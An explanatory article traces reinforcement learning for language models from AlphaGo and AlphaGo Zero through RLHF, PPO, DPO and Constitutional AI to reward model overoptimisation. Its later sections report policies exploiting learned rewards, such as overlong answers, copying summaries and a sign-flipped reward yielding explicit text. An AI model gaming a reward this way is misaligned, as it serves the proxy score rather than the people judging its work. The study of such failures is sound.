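# Reinforcement learning for language models after AlphaGo: preference rewards, outcome rewards and step-level rewards

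## How AlphaGo learned, and why language models learn differently

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It needs only the score, unlike supervised learning, which shows the program a correct answer for every example. AI companies apply reinforcement learning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after training them on enormous amounts of writing to predict text.

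The score used to train a language model can come from people who compare answers, from a program that checks the final result, or from a grader that marks each step of the reasoning. Marking every step is appealing because it gives more detail than one mark at the end. People disagree about whether it trains a model to reason more efficiently, and they often start by comparing language models with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo's successor learned from a corrected target for every move it played, while most language models learn from one number per answer.

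### Learning from a score

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. The model is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability. One complete attempt, from prompt to final token, is a rollout, and its score is the reward. The usual symbols, also used in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), are s for a state, a for an action and π for the policy.

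Suppose a checking program gives an answer a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. That number contains no instruction about which of the model's billions of weights to change. The policy gradient, a method that goes back to work by R. J. Williams in 1992, gets round this. It looks at the tokens that the model actually wrote, works out how each weight affects their log-probabilities, and moves the weights in proportion to the reward:

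change in weights ∝ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that most quickly increases the quantity after it, and the sum covers all the tokens in the rollout. Averaged over many rollouts, these updates raise the expected reward.

If all rewards are positive, say between 7 and 10, the raw rule pushes up every sampled answer, including the poor ones. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline b, the reward expected from this policy on this prompt. The difference, A = R − b, is called the advantage. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts has a baseline of 0.3, so each token of a correct answer gets a push of +0.7 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.3. Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy. It does not bias the update, because the probabilities of all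 possible next tokens add up to one, so a push of constant size on whichever token the model samples cancels out on average.

A finer baseline would change from token to token. The value function V(s) is the expected final reward from a given point s if the current policy continues, and Q(s, a) is the same expectation just after action a. Their difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of that action. If a half-written solution has a 30% chance of reaching the correct answer, and the next line sets up the right equation and raises the chance to 80%, that line has an advantage of +0.5.

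The training program receives only the reward at the end, not these intermediate chances. Working out which steps earned the reward is called the credit assignment problem. The simplest policy gradient for language models does not solve this problem and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Training therefore makes a pointless detour more likely if the answer is correct, and makes nine sound lines less likely if a slip in the tenth makes the answer wrong.

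### AlphaGo in 2016

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and compete for territory. It has no running score to show whether a move was good. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and that a game lasts about 150 moves, so the full tree of possible games has roughly 250^150 branches. AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to make searching this tree manageable. A policy network proposed a few plausible moves, which reduced the breadth of the search, and a value network estimated who would win from a position, which reduced its depth.

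DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate people, on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the update multiplied the log-probability gradient of every move by that final result. This is the policy gradient with one outcome reward for the whole game, the same scheme language models use now. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

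The value network learned last, from the results of self-play games. When the team trained it on whole human games, it memorised their outcomes, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result. They fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. A single pass through the value network was then almost as accurate as playing the game out many times with the policy trained by reinforcement learning, and took 15,000 times less computation.

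AlphaGo used tree search to choose its moves during play, but its policy network never learned from that search. The search worked better with candidate moves from the network trained to imitate people than with those from the network trained by reinforcement learning, even though the latter was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that people choose a more varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

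So the contrast with language-model training applies to AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in *Nature* in October 2017, and it is a little misleading to draw it with the original AlphaGo.

### AlphaGo Zero and one move of search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, stopped using human games and made the search part of training. One network took in the board and produced a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). It started from random weights and played only against itself.

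To choose a move, the program ran Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one position at a time. For every move a in every position s of the tree it stored a visit count N, an average value Q and the network's initial probability P. Each pass through the tree, or simulation, went like this:

1. Selection. Start at the current position and keep following the move with the highest Q + U, where U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a)) and c is a constant. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the visits to a move pile up, and Q takes over.
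2. Evaluation. On reaching a position not yet in the tree, run the network on it once. Store its probabilities for the next moves, and take its v as the estimate of who wins from here.
3. Backup. Walk back to the root. Add one to the visit count of each move on the path and fold v into its average, with the sign flipped for the opponent's moves.

After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program picked its move according to the visit counts at the root.

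Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. After 100 simulations, the first move has 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, the second has 30 visits and 0.25, and the third has 10 visits and −0.20. The bonuses are nearly equal, at about 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09, so the second move has the highest total and the next simulation follows it. If the new position it reaches is evaluated at 0.40, the second move then has 31 visits and an average of about 0.255. If the averages stay near these levels, the visit counts will be roughly 150, 1,440 and 10 after 1,600 simulations.

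As shares of the total these are 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01. The network had favoured the first move, and less than half a second of looking ahead overturned that. AlphaGo Zero's training consisted in teaching the network to give the searched distribution straight away. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, had two main parts:

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

Here π(a) is the share of search visits each move received, and z is the result of the game, +1 or −1. A small third term kept the weights from growing. The second term gives the policy a target at every position, whether or not the player went on to win. The target is a full distribution over moves, so it also shows how the runner-up moves compared. The improved network then guided a better search, which produced better targets.

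The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games, after which AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. On the Elo scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. The same network rated 3,055 without search, which shows that training had moved much of the search's strength into the network, but not all of it.

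In practice, the search usually gives a better move than the network's first guess, but there is no guarantee, Eric Jang said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* in May 2026. Jang is a robotics researcher who formerly worked at Google DeepMind and spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo. If the value estimates at the ends of the branches are wrong, the errors travel up the tree, and the search can do worse than the network's first guess. This can happen when programs resign early and the network gets worse at predicting how endgames turn out. Jang's remedy is to forbid resignation in about 10% of games, so that the value estimates stay tied to real results.

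AlphaGo Zero therefore still depended on the outcome reward, which trained the value network that made the move-by-move targets reliable. It learned what makes a position good from wins and losses alone, averaged over millions of games, and the policy benefited from this at every move.

### A hundred games

Jang used a thought experiment to show what happens without the search. Two equally strong policies, A and B, play 100 games of 300 moves. A wins 51 and B wins 49. They play identically except in one game, where A happens to make a better move than usual, and this move accounts for the extra win. A is then trained to imitate the moves from the games it won. If all 300 moves in each game are counted, that is 51 × 300 = 15,300 moves, of which one is better than A's usual play and the rest only reinforce what A already does.

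On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang counted 99 × 300 uninformative moves across the other games, which the podcast's flashcards for the episode round to 30,000. On either count, uninformative moves far outnumber informative ones. The problem would be worse in a real log of games, because a 51–49 split would not show that A is better. Two equal players would typically finish about five wins above or below 50 by luck.

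The ideal update would reinforce only the one good move, and a perfect value function would make that possible. Its estimate of A's chances would stay flat through the neutral moves and jump at the good one, so only that move would have an advantage above zero. But the system would first have to learn this value function from the same noisy results. A cruder fix is to train on millions of games. The neutral moves then appear in wins about as often as in losses, so their updates cancel out, while the good move appears in wins more often. Jang said explicitly that imitating winners can work if there are enough games.

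He also had some experience with this. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast flashcards, he ran a version that chose its moves with tree search but trained the policy only on games it had won, and it stalled at about a 50% win rate against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program from 2020. That was a single unreviewed run on a small budget, and DeepMind's 2016 result points the other way, since plain outcome rewards improved a policy network well beyond its starting point. The example explains well why such learning is slow, but it is weak evidence that it fails.

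In Jang's account, search improves play without having to determine which moves won the game. It supplies a better move for each position that came up, in lost games as well as won ones.

### Why the search does not carry over to text

The natural next thought is to run the same search over reasoning. Jang gave several reasons why this has not worked so far.

A search tree is much wider for text than for Go. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model has around 100,000 tokens at every position. Single tokens are also too small to be sensible moves. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* treats whole sentences as actions, which makes the tree much shallower, but the number of possible next sentences has no practical limit.

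Visit counts stop being useful when there are too many possible continuations. The bonus U is informative because the search returns to the same move hundreds of times and can compare its count with those of other moves. In text, Jang pointed out, the search will most likely never sample the same continuation twice. Every count is then 0 or 1, so the counts can no longer guide the search or serve as the training target. A program can sample a handful of continuations and treat them as the only legal moves, but two branches may word the same idea differently, and the search will then explore it twice. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) attributes the problem to what a "visit" means in a tree of language, and replaces the separate counts with learned ones that carry over between related lines of reasoning.

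It is also hard to estimate the value of a half-finished argument. In Go, a few lines of code can determine the winner from a completed board, and positions close to the end are nearly as easy to judge, so reliable values spread backward from there. A partial proof gives much less evidence of whether it will succeed. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of the area, ranks the design of this estimate among the most critical challenges and notes that in mathematics one logical fault invalidates everything after it. The steps after the fault can still look correct for a long time. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, ran into both the breadth problem and the value problem when it tried tree search for its R1 model, and abandoned the attempt.

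Measurements from 2026 mostly support Jang's caution. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* ran AlphaZero-style search (AlphaZero is the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess) on school-level word problems and on a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers. Accuracy fell as the search grew beyond a moderate number of simulations. The paper's fix changes how the search divides its simulations among candidates, so at least part of the problem seems to come from the selection rule, not only from the values. These tests used search to find answers, without any training. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* reports that search during training can still bring only modest gains over methods that score whole rollouts.

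Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it is still undecided whether looking ahead along several lines of thought will work for language models. He expects researchers to revisit the idea, perhaps in a form quite unlike AlphaGo's. He thinks mathematics is a better candidate than something like a business negotiation, because one can back up in a proof and see which paths looked good. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that language models already do something similar within a single rollout, when they try an approach, find that it fails and go back. Jang agreed that they manage something that looks like human reasoning without an explicit tree.

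Better moves can also come from a teacher policy instead of a tree search. In StarCraft, a video game where searching ahead is impractical, AlphaStar's developers used ordinary win-or-lose rewards to train specialist policies to beat particular opponents. They then trained a general player to imitate the specialists' choices, so it still had a target for every action.

### Three meanings of "efficient"

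AlphaGo Zero looks extremely efficient next to the policy gradient, and whether it was depends on the unit.

Sample efficiency is the performance gained per rollout. AlphaGo Zero is much more sample-efficient than methods that learn only from a game's final result of ±1, because each game gives it a corrected distribution over moves for every position.

Total-compute efficiency is the performance gained per unit of all computation spent, including the computation that produced the scores. The lead is much less clear on this measure. Each searched move takes up to 1,600 runs of the network, while a move played straight from the policy takes one, so the computation used for one searched game could produce up to about 1,600 games without search. Search is more efficient on this measure only if the network learns more from the one searched game than from all the others. That may well be true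 in Go, but neither AlphaGo paper reports the comparison.

Wall-clock efficiency is the performance gained per hour, and it depends heavily on how much work can run in parallel. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, whereas the older version had trained for several months. But at 0.4 seconds a move, a 300-move game takes two minutes, so playing 4.9 million such games in three days requires running over 2,000 at once. Playing the same games on a single machine would have given the same sample efficiency but taken years.

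The cost of producing the scores is the easiest part of a training budget to leave out. Jang's final training run cost about $3,000 in rented computing, far less than DeepMind spent, but his program reached its strength by training against KataGo, which somebody else had already paid to develop. Likewise, a language model that has every reasoning step scored may need half as many rollouts and still cost more to train, if scoring the steps costs more than generating them.

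## Reward models learned from human preferences, 2017–2023

A short program can determine who won a game of Go, but nobody can write one that determines whether a summary is good or a reply is helpful. The closest substitute for summaries was ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with people's choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE matched those choices about 57% of the time for summaries from an ordinary model, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from a better model.

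Training uses far more answers than people could score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues put each policy through 2 million rollouts but had at most 60,000 human judgements to train it with. They therefore trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the judgements and score the rollouts. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare some answers, the reward model learns from those comparisons, and the policy then learns to raise the reward model's score.

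### Backflips from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how little human effort it could take to learn a reward model from preferences. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without access to the real score. People watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The team trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, so people kept seeing the policy's latest behaviour.

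On eight robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Some policies matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one for Q*bert never got past the first level. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions and spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The team also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward.

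These reward models gave a reward at every moment, although people judged only whole clips. Training adjusted the predicted rewards so that the preferred clip had the higher total. On the robotics tasks, 1,400 comparisons generated by a program from the true reward gave slightly better results than the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. In the driving game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy trained on their preferences also did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's score. This is early evidence that finer-grained rewards can help, but the human-feedback results came from one run per task.

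The team also had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When it collected them only at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

### From comparisons to a score

Comparisons between answers are easier to use than numerical ratings. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that two good labelers, the people paid to judge the answers, often used the scale differently. The labelers' ratings also drifted as the policy changed.

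The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a number r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model learns by reducing this loss over all the comparisons:

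loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is σ(1) = 0.73. If the person prefers the first, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and the update moves the two scores closer together. If more people make that same choice, further updates eventually raise the second summary's score above the first's.

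The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as scores of 2 and 1, and a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Only differences matter in the Elo ratings of chess and Go players too, and a lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.15.

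The reward model is usually a language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number for the prompt and the whole answer.

The formula puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, as if everyone had the same preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so about a quarter of the comparisons would have come out differently with another labeler. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. The small gap suggests that the models had learned preferences the group shared rather than individual quirks. But all the labelers were recruited through the same process, and Ouyang and colleagues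 say that the method matches the preferences of a specific group, not human values in general.

### The penalised objective

In the last stage the policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. If x is the prompt and y the answer, training maximises the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the policy, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually one already trained to imitate good answers written by people. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

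The reward term pushes the policy beyond imitating its training data, which would reproduce the poor examples along with the good ones. The reward model was trained only on answers from certain models, and its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different, so the KL penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model can score reliably. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving one high-scoring answer every time. If its weight β is too small, the score can keep rising while people's opinion of the answers falls, a failure known as overoptimisation.

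Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more likely than the reference model does. The log-ratio is 100 × log 1.05, or about 4.9, and the penalty is 0.49. This shift increases the reward after the penalty only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.49.

A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed how separate the jobs of the reward and the penalty are. The bug reversed the signs of both, so training pushed the policy toward low scores while still keeping it close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English.

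Ouyang and colleagues added a third term, which rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from the original training data. Without it, reinforcement learning made their models do worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The extra term greatly reduced these declines without much changing how often labelers preferred the models' outputs.

### How one score reaches every token

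The language models receive a preference reward only at the end of a response, whereas the 2017 robots received one at every step. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scores a complete summary, so the policy receives the score at the last token. Ouyang and colleagues calculate a KL penalty for every token, but it measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting model, not which words people preferred.

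Both teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In language-model training it normally comes with a learned value function, and the changes in its prediction as the answer grows serve as estimates of which parts helped. Here is an invented example for a three-sentence summary, leaving out the KL penalty:

| Point in the summary | Predicted final score | Change |
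|---|---|---|
| Before the first sentence | 0.5 | |
| After sentence 1, which gives the main event | 1.1 | +0.6 |
| After sentence 2, which adds a harmless detail | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| After sentence 3, which gets a name wrong | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Actual score from the reward model | 0.6 | +0.2 |

The summary scored 0.1 more than expected. The simplest policy gradient would give every token an advantage of +0.1, including the wrong name. With the value function, the first sentence gets most of the credit and the third gets the blame. The last +0.2 corrects the value function's prediction, and training moves its future predictions closer to the actual scores. PPO does this token by token, and a formula called generalised advantage estimation blends each change with the later ones, so that one bad prediction has less effect.

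This is still an outcome reward. Nobody judged the three sentences separately, so the value function must estimate their worth from the final scores of many summaries. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value function with the reward model's weights, but the reward model had learned from finished answers, so the value function's first estimates for half-written ones were probably rough.

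The "proximal" part of PPO limits how much the policy changes in one round. To get more out of each batch of rollouts, the algorithm makes several updates on it, and after the first of these the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. As *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, PPO maximises the average of

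min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the token's advantage and clip holds ρ within the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and a good token had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 improves the objective and raising it further does not.

Training this way takes a lot of computing because the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function can all be large networks. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train one policy with 6.7 billion weights. From 2024, many developers dropped the value function and used the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

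### Learning to summarise

Ziegler and colleagues were the first of these teams to apply the method to a large pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million weights. In their first experiments, the model continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and labelers chose the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86–88% of the time, and more data made little difference.

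Summarization was harder. Trained on 60,000 human judgements, the model mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news, but liked them slightly less than those of a program that returned the source's first three sentences.

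A model can easily produce accurate summaries by copying from the source text. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they judged 26 of the trained model's summaries accurate, against 8 from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries. The labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and checking for copied text is quick. The reward model seems to have learned what the labelers rewarded rather than what the researchers intended, a problem that a better training algorithm would not have fixed.

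Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected the data. They gave labelers detailed training, answered their questions in a chat room and sent them comparisons in large batches, which left time to check quality. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred the 6.7-billion-weight policy's summaries even more often, partly because they were longer, but still chose them about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length. This larger policy also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news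 summaries.

This is good evidence that training on preferences can improve a model more than making it larger can, but it does not show that comparisons are the best use of labelers' time. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test what the same effort would have achieved if labelers had written high-quality summaries for the model to imitate.

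### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. They started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that continued text well but often failed to do what users asked. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

First, GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since nine answers yield 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together. Finally, they trained the policy with PPO on 31,000 further prompts, using a reward model with 6 billion weights to score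 its answers.

Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons when both had 175 billion weights, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt also included examples of good behaviour. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to a given text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

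The smaller InstructGPT model gave people more of what they had asked for than GPT-3 did, on prompts that were mostly for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The test does not show that the smaller model knew more or reasoned better. The comparison also mixes the effect of the example answers with that of reinforcement learning. A fairer measure of the preference stage compares InstructGPT with a model of the same size fine-tuned only on the example answers. InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time.

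Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs about as often as those who had, so the preference for InstructGPT was not limited to the people whose judgments trained it.

### Direct preference optimisation

PPO-based training is complicated, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the policy that learns from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution to the penalised objective. For any reward r, the best possible policy is

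π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy weights the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 2.0 and 1.0. If β is 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If β is 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is smaller, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12.

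Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it means adding up a term for every possible answer to the prompt, which is hopeless for text, so nobody can use the formula directly. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy under training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

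loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training moves the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −3. The difference multiplied by β is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the predicted preference is 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. When the team removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

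In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it at summarising and replying to single messages. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training much simpler and more stable.

In theory, dropping the separate reward model does not limit what the policy can learn. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the policy can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a shift that affects all answers to a prompt equally. In practice, a separate reward model can score new answers as the policy generates them, while standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy during training. This could matter as the policy's answers move away from those people compared. Ziegler and colleagues had found that collecting new comparisons during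 training made little difference for style tasks but seemed important for summarization.

DPO also produces no separate reward model for other tasks, such as picking the best of several finished answers. The log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference model can provide a score, but computing it requires both models. DPO has no value function either. Its update applies one weight to the whole chosen answer and the opposite weight to the whole rejected one, so it does not explicitly identify the sentence that decided the comparison.

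### Preferences from an AI judge

DPO still needs somebody to compare the answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, describes how a language model can make some of the comparisons. Its developers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harmful answers. A language model reads two answers to a prompt and judges which one fits a principle better. These judgements train a reward model in the same way as human comparisons, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

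The developers wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems. Their earlier training had encouraged the assistant to dodge harmful requests, and they wanted one that would explain its objections instead. Written principles are easier to inspect than thousands of individual choices, and they can be changed without a new round of human labelling.

AI feedback makes comparisons cheaper, but the score still comes at the end of the whole answer. The policy also learns the judge's mistakes. If the judge favours long or confident answers, collecting more of its judgements will only make the reward model reproduce that bias more precisely.

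### Preference training in 2026

The methods of 2017–2023 are now the older part of reinforcement learning for language models, but developers still use them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes RLHF as a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences. It treats the two-stage procedure, with a separate reward model, as standard and DPO as the best-known one-stage alternative. A survey of RLHF is likely to stress its importance, but this one gives a sound reason. Qualities such as politeness, tone, harmlessness and creativity have no single correct answer that a program could check, and people find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one.

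## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised, 2020–2026

A reward model can predict people's preferences well and still be a poor training objective. Developers usually test it on comparisons held out from its training data, so the test answers come from the same models as the training answers. Optimisation then moves the policy toward the answers that score highest, including ones the reward model overrates. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the training data, but few ran past 300 words. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which also works on the held-out test. The policy then learns to write 2,000-word answers, which are far longer than those in the test.

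Stiennon and colleagues had seen this overoptimisation with summaries in 2020. Moderate optimisation produced summaries that people liked more, but after much more optimisation, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Mapping this decline with human judges would be very expensive, because every point on the curve needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language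 model's answers against a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways: best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold score first rose and later fell, and two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows slowly with the number of samples, N.

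In the first formula, the gain grows with d and the loss with d², so the loss is negligible at first but eventually exceeds the gain. The peak comes at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 4 answers gains 0.64, the best of 150 gains 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66, barely more than the best of 4. In the second formula, the loss builds up more slowly, and the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). This formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

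Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy's answers moving outside the range where the reward model learned anything reliable, because noise alone need not make quality fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus random noise, and both follow a bell curve, picking high scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Quality then rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. For example, if quality has three times the variance of the noise, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.75 points of quality on average. On their reading, noise lowers α, and the move outside that range accounts for most of β.

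One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that a small proxy model scored highest was a sponge out of 10 samples, a tornado out of 100, and a pothole out of 30,000. The tornado had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score, while the gold model rated the pothole slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages.

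### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with reward model size, so larger models helped almost entirely by slowing the decline.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, whereas training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

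A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies.

The standard KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not its gold score. The penalty's effect on quality was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that these results could depend heavily on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

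The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted their results.

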